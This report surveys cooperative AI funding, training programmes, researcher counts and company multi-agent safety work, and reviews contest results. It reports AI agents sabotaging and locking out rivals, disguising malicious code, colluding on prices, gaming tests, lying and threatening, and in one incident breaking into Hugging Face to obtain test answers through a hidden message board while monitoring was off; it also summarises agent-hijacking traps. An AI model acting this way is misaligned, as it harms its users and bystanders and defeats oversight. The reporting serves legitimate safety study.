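The Cooperative AI Foundation's first two grants created academic posts, one by founding a laboratory devoted to the subject and the other by adding a researcher to a broader laboratory. Macroscopic Ventures paid most of the cost of the new laboratory. The foundation later ran summer schools and fellowships for students. Hundreds of people have now received some training in the field, but probably only about 15 to 40 academics work mainly on conflict and cooperation among advanced AI systems.

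### A new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) develops decision theory and game theory for advanced AI agents. Computer scientist Vincent Conitzer left Duke University to lead it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, Macroscopic gave the lab $3 million and the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000. ExpertFile's directory profile *Vincent Conitzer* says both grants started in January 2022 and would last three to five years.

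FOCAL therefore had between $700,000 and about $1.2 million a year. If a doctoral student or postdoc costs $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, that would pay for seven to eleven people, or somewhat fewer after the cost of workshops, seminars and visitors. The gifts gave Conitzer, who already had a chair at Duke, a reason to concentrate on this subject, and paid for younger people to work on it too.

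FOCAL began by advertising for a postdoc and encouraging students to apply for doctorates. At least three doctoral students have worked there: Emanuel Tewolde, Ratip Emin Berker and Caspar Oesterheld, who was also the assistant director. There have probably been more, because students with no other link to the field's funders and training programmes are easy to miss.

The foundation's grant ended in 2025, and Macroscopic's will run out by the start of 2027 if it lasts the full five years. Conitzer was still at Carnegie Mellon in 2026, but a professor's job doesn't depend on a grant as a student's does. Tewolde and Berker won the foundation's PhD fellowship in January 2025. The foundation fully funded only half of that round's fellows and doesn't say which ones. If it fully funded Tewolde and Berker, it has continued to support FOCAL's staff through a different budget.

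### One postdoc at Oxford

The foundation's grant to the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) was much smaller. The foundation announced the grant as $200,000 and later recorded it as £166,370, which is the same sum at about $1.20 to the pound. The grant ran from 2021 to 2023 and paid for the lab's first postdoc, Christian Schroeder de Witt. FLAIR studies machine learning among multiple agents, including agents that consider how the others learn and may try to influence that learning.

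FLAIR found other funding when the grant ended. Its head, Jakob Foerster, won a European Research Council starter grant in 2023 and later received awards from JPMorgan and Amazon, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Jakob Foerster*. The Foerster Lab has also advertised for another postdoc to develop safe and efficient learning methods for agents that work together. Schroeder de Witt stayed at Oxford and now supervises students there, two of whom joined the foundation's PhD fellowship in 2025. Two of Foerster's students joined in 2026.

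The Cooperative AI Foundation claims only that its grant helped Foerster's laboratory to grow faster. The modest grant seems to have contributed to a laboratory with several funders and a new supervisor with students of his own. Foerster was already a well-known researcher with a post at Oxford, and would very likely have built a group without it.

It is also hard to say how much of FLAIR's growth has gone to AI conflict research. Foerster lists AI and science among the group's interests, along with "anything but supervised learning that is well motivated", and once split the working week equally between Oxford and Meta. JPMorgan's award was for work on AI in finance. Schroeder de Witt now specialises in multi-agent security, which belongs in the middle circle. Of the four students, only Shashank Reddy Chirra clearly belongs in the inner circle, for work on negotiation between agents whose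 aims partly conflict.

FOCAL cost about 17 times as much as the FLAIR grant. The extra money funded several more posts and a laboratory whose stated purpose is the subject its donors care about. The FLAIR grant was probably better value for multi-agent research in general, but it gave donors much less assurance of getting research on threats and failed bargaining.

### From summer school to PhD

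Students can now enter the field through several programmes. The table leaves out the foundation's first summer school and the places it has supported in general AI safety programmes.

| Programme | Year | Applications | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI summer school | 2024 | – | 46 |
| Cooperative AI summer school | 2025 | – | Over 65 |
| Cooperative AI summer school | 2026 | – | 45 |
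| Cooperative AI PhD fellowship | 2025 | 150 or 177 | 16, eight fully funded |
| Cooperative AI PhD fellowship | 2026 | 240 | 14 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) summer fellowship | 2020 to 2024 | – | Nine or more a year |
| CLR summer fellowship | 2025 | A record number | 4 |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | 2026 | Over 1,000 | 10 |

The summer schools last four or five days and cover much more than AI conflict. The 2025 school included talks on game theory, democratic deliberation and self-driving cars, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*. The foundation deliberately selects some people from the social sciences and complex systems research, as well as computer scientists.

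The PhD fellowship is a much larger commitment to each person. The trustees' report gives 150 applications for the first round, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177. The higher figure is probably right, because the foundation later described the 240 applications for 2026 as a 35 per cent increase. On that figure, the acceptance rate was 9 per cent for 2025, and it fell to just under 6 per cent for 2026.

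In the first round, the foundation judged 30 per cent of the applications to be relevant and of high quality, which left about 50 students for 16 places. In its open call that year, however, the foundation found too few research projects to fund.

The foundation could probably have afforded more fellows. It recorded £278,142 for PhD fellowships in 2024, or about £35,000 per student if all of it went to the eight who were fully funded. Funding 50 people at that rate would have cost about £1.7 million, which its reserves would have covered. It had reason to be cautious, because an initial assessment is a low bar and each student also needs a supervisor who knows the subject.

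Money is also less likely to change what a student does if the student already has other funding. At least 21 of the 30 fellows in the two rounds had already started a doctorate when the foundation announced their places. Niklas Lauffer, for instance, began a PhD at Berkeley in 2021, four years before becoming a fellow, and also held a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, according to Lauffer's CV. For such students the programme mainly provides contacts, computing and encouragement to stay with the subject. That support may be worth having, but the 30 fellowships shouldn't be counted as 30 new research posts.

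The 2026 round seems to have offered full support to fewer people. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, those it calls "scholars" ranked in the top 1 per cent of applicants and can receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. Taken literally, the top 1 per cent would be two or three of the 240 applicants, compared with eight people in the first round. The other fellows receive annual budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing, as well as travel to the foundation's events.

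The fellows' research is also broad. One new fellow is studying how agents coordinate covertly, and another will build a testbed with decoy agents that try to draw other agents into collusion. Others study how AI can help groups of people reach a consensus. Judging by their own descriptions, six to ten of the 30 fellows work mainly on conflict or cooperation among AI agents with different goals.

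### Mentoring programmes and Cape Town

Several fellows had already been through mentoring programmes that cover AI safety as a whole. More of them came from MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, than from any other programme. At least five of the 30 PhD fellows have been MATS scholars or fellows. One of them, Chandler Smith, worked there with Jesse Clifton on multi-agent systems. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, the foundation has supported cooperative AI researchers at MATS and a special track at PIBBSS, a fellowship that draws on the study of intelligence in nature and society.

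AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026, with funding and research oversight from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The ten fellows came from eight countries, among them South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil. Their mentors included Conitzer and researchers from MIT, the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind. The organisers accepted about 1% of applicants, according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

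*Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the charitable fundraising site Manifund, puts the full cost at about $20,500 a fellow. Stipends make up 46 per cent, accommodation 10 per cent and research managers' salaries 9 per cent. At that rate, ten fellows would have cost about $205,000, less than the foundation's average research grant to a university in 2024.

At the time of the appeal, the organisers had enough money for six fellows, with $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the foundation. The pledge initially depended on their finding another $35,000. They thought 12 to 15 fellows would be ideal, because six were too few to form much of a network. The University of Cape Town AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) had advertised 12 places, but only ten people took part.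 If money was the reason, the missing places would have cost about $41,000.

The Cape Town fellowship was open to anyone from undergraduates to professors and offered free flights, accommodation and $3,000 a month. Many people would apply for that with only a slight interest in cooperative AI, so the rejected applicants did not necessarily include hundreds of good researchers. The fellowship also covered human cooperation and the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over more decisions. At the closing event, one team presented a tool for testing whether agents can represent people faithfully in a debate, which is cooperative AI but not AI conflict research. Akash Kundu's project was closer to AI conflict research, since it concerned agents that cooperate because they can tell how similar they are.

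### The same people in several programmes

The programmes in the table add up to at least 245 places, but far fewer people than that have entered the field. The total counts Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, several times, because Sauerberg has been a CLR summer fellow, a visitor to FOCAL, a MATS scholar and a Cooperative AI PhD fellow, and also attended the 2026 summer school.

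The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* names eight people who won prizes or honourable mentions, and six of them had already been PhD fellows or taken part in the Cape Town fellowship. Sauerberg and two other returning fellows were in the team that won the best project prize, with a proposal on how changing what bargaining agents know might produce safe Pareto improvements. This is partly a good sign, because people who return are more likely to build a career in the subject. But the school is meant to bring in new people, and every returning participant takes a place a newcomer could have had.

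Some former students now help train others. Berker was an assistant mentor in Cape Town, where Claude Formanek, another PhD fellow, was research manager. Oesterheld taught at the 2026 summer school and has mentored for MATS, PIBBSS and CLR.

### Where they went

No organisation seems to have published a full record of what its former fellows and students did next, though a few destinations are known. Most of the PhD fellows are probably still studying, so a meaningful retention rate cannot be calculated for several years.

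| Person | Earlier place | Later position | Main subject afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | First postdoc at FLAIR | Supervisor at Oxford | Multi-agent security |
| Caspar Oesterheld | PhD student and assistant director at FOCAL | Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | How well AI models reason about questions with no checkable answer |
| Niklas Lauffer | PhD fellow, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Not yet clear |
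| Chandler Smith | PhD fellow, 2025 | Oxford and the Cooperative AI Foundation | How agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other |

All four stayed in AI research, and at least two still work mainly on interactions among agents. Oesterheld has kept a connection to the subject. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, much of his work at Redwood has been with Anthropic. In his summer school talk, he linked this work to bargaining and argued for improving how language models reason about fair bargaining and about which of several stable outcomes agents should settle on.

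The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* reports that Lauffer finished his PhD and was about to join Google DeepMind as a research scientist. His move is harder to classify, because his recent papers include work on coding agents but he also gave a seminar on multi-agent learning in June 2026. If companies hire the field's graduates to improve coding agents, donors will have paid to train people for work that didn't need charitable funding. Graduates who work on how agents behave toward each other may do more good at a company than at a university.

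Four people are too few to support a general conclusion, and funders are more likely to publicise a fellow who joins a famous company than one who gives up research. CLR's records are a little more informative, since at least three of its summer fellows later joined its staff, though the programme had roughly fifty places.

### How many academics work mainly on the inner circle?

The estimate below covers university professors, postdocs and students whose research is mainly about conflict or cooperation among AI agents with different goals. It starts from the Cooperative AI Foundation's grant holders, the mentors and speakers at its programmes, and the 30 PhD fellows, and classifies them by the descriptions of their work.

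| Group | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| Established researchers | 4 | 8 |
| Cooperative AI PhD fellows | 6 | 10 |
| Other students and postdocs | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 14 | 42 |

The strict count of established researchers consists of Conitzer, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Zhijing Jin and Tan Zhi-Xuan. The generous count adds people such as Michael Wellman and Natasha Jaques, who lead relevant projects but also do a lot of other multi-agent research. Most of the foundation's 17 named grant holders up to 2024 are in neither count, because receiving one grant on cooperation doesn't mean that cooperation is a professor's main subject.

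The estimate is weakest for the last group, because it rests on the assumption that each established researcher has one to three students or postdocs working on the subject who aren't PhD fellows. This seems reasonable given the size of the foundation's grants. Kleiman-Weiner's, for example, is $293,574 over about two years, enough for one or two people at $100,000 a year each.

A range of 15 to 40 people is therefore about as precise as these records allow. It could be too low because it misses academics who have never dealt with the foundation, particularly economists, philosophers and political scientists. It could be too high because fellows have a reason to stress cooperation when they describe their research to a cooperative AI funder. The number of full-time equivalents is certainly smaller than the headcount, since professors also teach and sit on committees.

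The estimate leaves out general multi-agent researchers because including them would hide how few people study conflict itself. A professor who trains teams of warehouse robots, for example, may use the same algorithms as Conitzer's students, but the robots all work for one owner and have nothing to bargain over.

Contests give some idea of how many people have the relevant skills. In 2023 the foundation paid $134,175, or about $1,150 a team, for a contest in which 117 teams trained agents to bargain and cooperate with strangers in simulated worlds. Another contest in 2024 drew 197 participants. Each attracted several times as many people as the strict estimate of academics in the field, but most of the 2023 entrants presumably went back to other work when the contest ended.

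## Multi-agent safety teams in AI companies

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all employ people who study how AI agents interact, but most are trying to make agents more capable or to understand human society. Research on harm between agents that belong to different people is recent and seems to involve few staff. Six researchers wrote Google DeepMind's two main papers on the subject, and a team that Anthropic describes as small ran the company's main published experiments.

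### What outsiders can count

AI companies rarely publish the budget or size of a research team, so outsiders have to estimate these from author lists, team names, job advertisements and what employees say in public. Author lists don't show how much time each person spent on the work. Thirty people signed Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, and some of them may have worked on it for only a week. Anthropic's 2026 account of its multi-agent experiments lists no authors.

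Team names can be just as misleading. In a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown of OpenAI's multi-agent team called the team's name "a misnomer" because the team also works on getting models to think for longer. Job advertisements describe work that a company hopes somebody will do, and recruitment sites repost old vacancies as if they were new. Employees know what their teams do, but they have reasons to make the work sound important.

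### Eighty papers and no multi-agent safety

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most systematic attempt to measure company research. It covers papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Papers were included if the company had posted them on its website or employed the first author. Each paper was placed in the one category that suited it best.

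| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 |

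The absence of multi-agent safety papers from Delaney and colleagues' sample of 80 is weak evidence that companies published none. If 2 per cent of all company safety papers had been on the subject, a random sample of that size would still have contained none about one time in five. The sample also wasn't random. Delaney and colleagues searched partly by keywords in titles, so they missed papers with names like "Melting Pot 2.0". They say that the count understates what companies were doing, particularly DeepMind, which had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent".

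Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, checked the interpretability data in the mapping of company safety research and found that about half of DeepMind's papers were missing. He reported this in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the mapping. Interpretability papers have a distinctive vocabulary, so if the search missed half of them, it could easily have missed a few papers on cooperation. The mapping is good evidence that multi-agent safety was a very small part of company safety research up to mid-2024, but not that it was absent.

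Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 mapping's count. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the whole field, using only public information. Under the mapping's rules, at least two later publications would probably count as multi-agent safety, one from Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one from Anthropic in August 2026. At the old rate of about 31 papers a year, the three companies would have published around 70 more by late 2026, so two papers would be about 3 per cent of the total. The real share could be lower because the companies have probably published more than that, or higher because there may be other multi-agent papers.

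### From Melting Pot to post-AGI futures

DeepMind was studying cooperation before most of the field's donors began funding it, and most of the researchers who wrote the 2020 cooperative AI agenda worked there. In 2021, Joel Leibo and colleagues released Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for testing how agents behave towards others, including whether they cooperate. The later Concordia library simulates social situations using language-model agents that talk to each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation has based contests on both.

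Neither tool came from a team whose stated purpose was safety. In autumn 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for a *Research Scientist, Multi-Agent Artificial General Intelligence* to join a team that combined AI with the social, evolutionary and cognitive sciences. The team's core expertise was in theories of cooperation, and it wanted to use AI to advance social science and social science to build human-like AI. Applicants needed a keen interest in applying AI to the social sciences or evolution, and the listed duties didn't include reducing the risks of AI. This outer-circle research may be unusually useful to the inner circle, since a test of whether agents keep promises is valuable whatever its original purpose.

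Other multi-agent work at Google DeepMind is more plainly about capability. The job advert *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026) went online on 11 June 2026, the same day the company and its partners announced their joint call for safety research. The engineer would write new learning algorithms, make them run fast and build large simulations.

The clearest safety project is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), by five Google DeepMind researchers. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are each less than generally intelligent. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might send a second to find the news, a third to extract figures from company filings and a fourth to analyse them. None of them could write the report alone. If enough agents with enough different skills traded work this way, the network might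 become generally intelligent without any developer planning it, and tests of individual agents wouldn't reveal it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a defence with four layers: market rules, safe individual agents, monitoring and regulation. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each layer stops 90 per cent of dangerous events and their failures are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past all four, compared with one in ten if they all miss the same events. The paper's case for layers applies only when their failures are largely uncorrelated, which could be hard to achieve if the same AI model runs both the agents and the monitors.

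Tomašev and colleagues would also keep the market separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have people check the agents' outputs before those outputs affect anything outside the market. But customers mostly want agents that can act in the real world, so a company that isolated its agents this way would have less to sell. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the agent economy could grow faster than its safety infrastructure if connecting agents became cheap enough.

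The paper belongs in the middle circle. It covers collusion, coordination failures and the difficulty of assigning blame when many agents contribute to a harm, but threats and failed bargaining aren't its main subject. Schmidt Sciences lists it first among three papers that inspired the joint call.

Four of the five researchers then worked with Leibo on "AI Agent Traps", dated 28 March 2026 in the references of *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A trap is something placed in an agent's surroundings to hijack it, such as a web page with malicious instructions. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, the paper sorts traps into six categories by what they attack: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, dealings with other agents, or human supervisor. The paper also aims at safety, but only one category is about multiple agents, so most of the paper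 is agent security and belongs in the outer circle.

Thore Graepel's return to Google DeepMind looked more promising for cooperative AI. Graepel co-wrote the 2020 agenda and later left the company for the biotechnology firm Altos Labs. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) reports that he now leads a team working on "post-AGI futures". The company's advertisements for post-AGI research suggest that this mostly means forecasting and social science. The first, in April 2025, asked for research on AGI's effects on economics, law, health and education, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* advertised a more technical job that included finding scaling laws for "group agents", or rules for how a group's abilities grow with its size. Such laws could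 help predict when a patchwork becomes dangerous, but they would also show a company how to build a stronger one.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has prioritized other work over multi-agent safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. In structural risks, interacting agents could cause harm with no single system at fault (Axios, *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). In mid-2026, the team's hiring priorities were deep alignment, alignment stress testing, interpretability, agent control and amplified oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), according to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*.

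Rohin Shah, the plan's first author, has nevertheless argued publicly for the joint call. According to The Executive Brief's *DeepMind funds $10M multi-agent safety research to stop an online anarchy moment*, a second-hand summary of an interview, Shah thought companies might start deploying agents across the economy within months. So Google DeepMind's safety leaders take the problem seriously, but for now they seem to be funding outside researchers more than hiring their own.

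### Anthropic's turf war

Anthropic has published the experiments closest to AI conflict research. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes from its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's models. The team is small and belongs to the policy organisation, according to an Anthropic job advertisement. Its stated focus for 2026 was highly autonomous, self-improving AI, so multi-agent research was only part of its work.

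In one experiment, the team told three copies of a model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different new programming language. No copy knew about the others. Over four hours the agents usually came to treat one another as saboteurs. They locked each other out of accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

The team ran this 120 times for each model. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Anthropic doesn't conclude that more capable models will be more peaceful, because the models' ability to make peace didn't improve steadily with capability and a more capable agent can also use force faster.

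In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest, which the language that produced the fastest software would win. This is close to the simulated war in which two countries award a territory without fighting over it. The contest also went wrong in a way that the simple theory leaves out. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and the losing agents then gave up on what their users had asked for. If the three users had been rival companies, two of them might have been furious about an agreement they never approved.

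Another experiment put three to eight agents in a market where each tried to maximise its own profit and paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Copies of one model also tended to make the same choices independently. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a test with limited capacity, agents submitted 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

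These are real multi-agent failures, but Anthropic's agents all ran on its own models. Agents from different companies might agree less easily on prices and find it harder to recognise when a rival would accept peace. Much of the publication is about making teams of agents more productive. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computing power and searched more of the code, and the two methods were about equally efficient on the code that both searched. This research serves a company that wants to run large teams of agents, and its results could help attackers as well as defenders.

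### OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI's multi-agent team initially aimed to improve AI capabilities. When OpenAI began recruiting for the team, Brown described multi-agent research as "a path to even better AI reasoning", according to The Decoder's *What comes after o1*. In the 2025 interview with Latent Space, Brown compared current AI systems to cavemen and hoped that billions of AI agents could build a civilisation by cooperating and competing, as billions of humans had over thousands of years.

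The team may still have to solve some of the same problems as cooperative AI researchers. Brown pointed out that an agent can become superhuman at Go by playing against itself because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, and that the same method produces strange behaviour outside such games. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues made a similar criticism of the games the field favoured. But OpenAI can meet Brown's standard for success if its agents solve harder problems, even if nobody has studied how they affect other people's agents.

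Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents set up a hidden message board, shared ways to break in and cited each other's actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent played an important part in making them defer to one another. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the tests, and third parties are still investigating, so the cause isn't settled. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in the subject getting attention.

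Meta's best-known contribution is Cicero, a 2022 system that negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy and ranked among the top 10 per cent of players. Noam Brown, who helped build it, later left for OpenAI. Some safety researchers liked that Cicero's planned moves controlled what it said, but Meta built it to play well. Meta has no publicly visible multi-agent safety team.

Microsoft has done more, though mostly as scattered research projects. Its researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents for customers and businesses deal with each other. According to AIgazine's *Multiagent AI systems face 15 emerging social risks*, some also worked with colleagues from IBM and the Allen Institute for AI on a study of 15 social risks among interacting agents, including price collusion without explicit agreement. Neither project shows how many people Microsoft employs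 on the subject.

| Company | Team or project | Main aim | Studies harm between different owners' agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Multi-Agent AGI team | Social science and human-like AI | Indirectly |
| Google DeepMind | "Distributional AGI Safety" | Safety | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | "AI Agent Traps" | Safety | In part |
| Google DeepMind | Post-AGI research | Forecasting and social science | Unclear |
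| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team's experiments | Safety and capability | Yes, using copies of its own models |
| OpenAI | Multi-agent team | Capability | No sign of it |
| Meta | Cicero | Capability | No |
| Microsoft | Magentic Marketplace and the study of 15 risks | Understanding agent markets and risks | Yes |

### Who pays when agents fail each other

Companies that sell agents want them to work well with other agents, so donors may not need to fund this research. This argument is strong when one customer owns all the agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found that models that behaved safely alone could behave less safely in teams. The tasks included building software to sort patients with suspected sepsis. Agents in teams checked less often for problems with the whole system and tended to treat the problems they noticed as someone else's responsibility. More capable models showed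 no clear improvement.

Having the agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably make them safer. But safety returned to a single agent's level when Jones put one agent in charge of it or had a coordinator publish safety requirements. A company could add either measure to its product quickly, and its customers would have good reason to want it. Neither works as easily for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, because nobody has the authority to appoint a safety lead over both.

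A company can gain much less from safety research than the public does. Suppose that failures between agents cost $100 million a year, with half the losses falling on bystanders and half on the agents' users, in proportion to how many agents each company supplies. A company with 30 per cent of the agents would bear $15 million a year even if it compensated its own users in full. A $20 million research programme that prevented half of one year's failures would save everyone combined $50 million, but the company only $7.5 million. The company would have no financial reason to fund the programme unless it expected the benefits to last for several years.

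Delaney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by looking at companies' reputations, regulation and the usefulness of their products. The need to make useful products gives companies a reason to study how agents interact. But if several companies' agents cause a failure together, the public may not know whom to blame, and governments may struggle to write rules that hold anyone responsible. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant to companies but thought it might progress slowly without outside money.

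Their forecasts deserve some caution. They also expected companies to find model organisms unattractive, because deliberately making a model misbehave looks bad and may create legal liability. OpenAI and Anthropic have since followed up work on emergent misalignment, even though it involves making models misbehave. Commercial incentives are a weaker guide to what companies study than they seem, perhaps because many of the researchers care about safety for its own sake.

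Companies' record since 2024 is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim that they won't do this work. Anthropic published evidence that its own models would form cartels, even though this reflects badly on its products. It has also changed its training because of such behaviour. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8.

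But as of late August 2026, according to Anderson, the same test was the only multi-agent evaluation in the safety documents that companies publish with new models, apart from some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5. A company can buy access to a rival's model and test its own agents against it, but it can't retrain the rival's model if the two behave badly together. When Google DeepMind launched the joint call, it similarly said that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone".

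The companies could share multi-agent safety work. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks by mid-September. If they also test their agents together, that would remove one of the best arguments for leaving this work to donors. Delaney and colleagues warned that competition law might hinder such cooperation, although it often allows rivals to work together on technical standards.

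## What the funded projects produced

The field's grants have paid for contests, simulated worlds, theorems and a list of risks. The list has had the clearest effect outside research. It seems to have influenced a European code of practice for AI companies, and it helped shape the $10 million call for proposals of June 2026. There is little public evidence that the other projects changed how any company trains or tests its models.

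In the table, an output is something a project makes, such as a paper, a piece of software or an event. An effect is a change somebody else makes because of an output, such as retraining a model, adopting a new test or rewriting a rule.

| Project | Cost to its funders | Main output | Known effect outside research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot contest, 2023 | $134,175 | New test scenarios, 23 final entries | None |
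| Concordia contest, 2024 | At least $12,000 in prizes | A test for language-model agents, 25 final entries | None |
| GovSim | $293,574, plus other funders' money | An open simulation that other researchers use | None |
| Theorem on similar agents | Part of FOCAL's $3.5 million | A proof and small experiments | None |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's budget | Theory and draft proposals to AI companies | None |
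| Whether training produces spite | £74,344, plus a Foresight Institute grant | Experiments, unpublished at the end of 2025 | None |
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Mostly staff time | A classification of risks | The European code and the 2026 call |

### A contest that rewarded killing strangers

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* lists the organisers' aims for the Melting Pot contest, which were to drive progress in multi-agent learning, build agreement on how to measure cooperation and bring in more researchers. The foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. But *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 73 teams entered agents in the first phase and 23 reached the final, so the grant came to about $5,800 per finalist.

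The teams built agents for four simulated worlds with 7 to 16 players each. In one of them, everybody benefits if somebody cleans up, but each agent earns more by collecting rewards while others clean. The organisers then tested the agents alongside others whose behaviour the teams had never seen. A team's agents were the majority in some tests and the minority in others. The final used 51 of these tests and ran each one 80 times. A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, and eight of the 23 teams scored higher than the best earlier agents.

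The winning team wrote separate rules for each world instead of training its agents. The rules included a way to tell teammates from strangers. The team did very well in a few worlds and badly in others. Many of the highest-scoring entries left the strangers around them badly off. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the territory peacefully.

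The scoring encouraged this. If three agents would each earn 3 from a territory worth 9, two of them could kill the third and earn 4.5 each, raising their team's score by half. A score based on all the agents' combined reward would have stayed at 9, so it would not have revealed the problem either. A score based on the worst-off agent would have fallen from 3 to 0. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the organisers should have used several measures of welfare, ranked the teams separately in each world and made the final tests more varied.

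A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports their diagnosis. It estimated each entry's abilities by comparing the entry's results with the kinds of cooperation each test required. The top entries were more likely to score well where a test required no cooperation, and some low-scoring entries were better cooperators. The fact that eight teams beat the earlier agents is therefore weak evidence of progress in cooperation. The contest was more useful as a lesson about measurement, and the organisers planned to apply that lesson to their next contest.

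Some version of the contest would probably have happened without the foundation. DeepMind had already released the test suite (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021), and it co-sponsored the contest and supplied several of its organisers. But the sponsors offered up to $50,000 of computing to teams that needed it, and the contest might well have been smaller without the foundation's money.

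### Haggling, strikes and raiders

The Concordia contest tested language-model agents in situations described in text. In some, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, or two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In others, friends with different tastes had to agree on a pub, or reality-show contestants played small games, including Chicken. A language model acted as game master and decided what happened after each move.

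*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 197 participants made 878 submission attempts and 25 teams entered a final agent. Each team wrote the code around a language model, such as the code that managed its memory and prompted it with questions before it acted. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by using a better one. The teams didn't know the final situations or the other characters in advance.

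The Cooperative AI Foundation says that 15 submissions did better than the best baseline agent. This is true, but some of them did so by a tiny margin. The organisers ranked agents with Elo, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that an agent does better than one rated d points below it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The top entry had 1,588 points and the baseline 1,477, so the top entry should beat the baseline about 65 per cent of the time. The fifteenth entry had 1,480, which gives it a 50.4 per cent chance of doing so. In a separate statistical analysis, Smith and colleagues found that only five entries were significantly better than the baseline.

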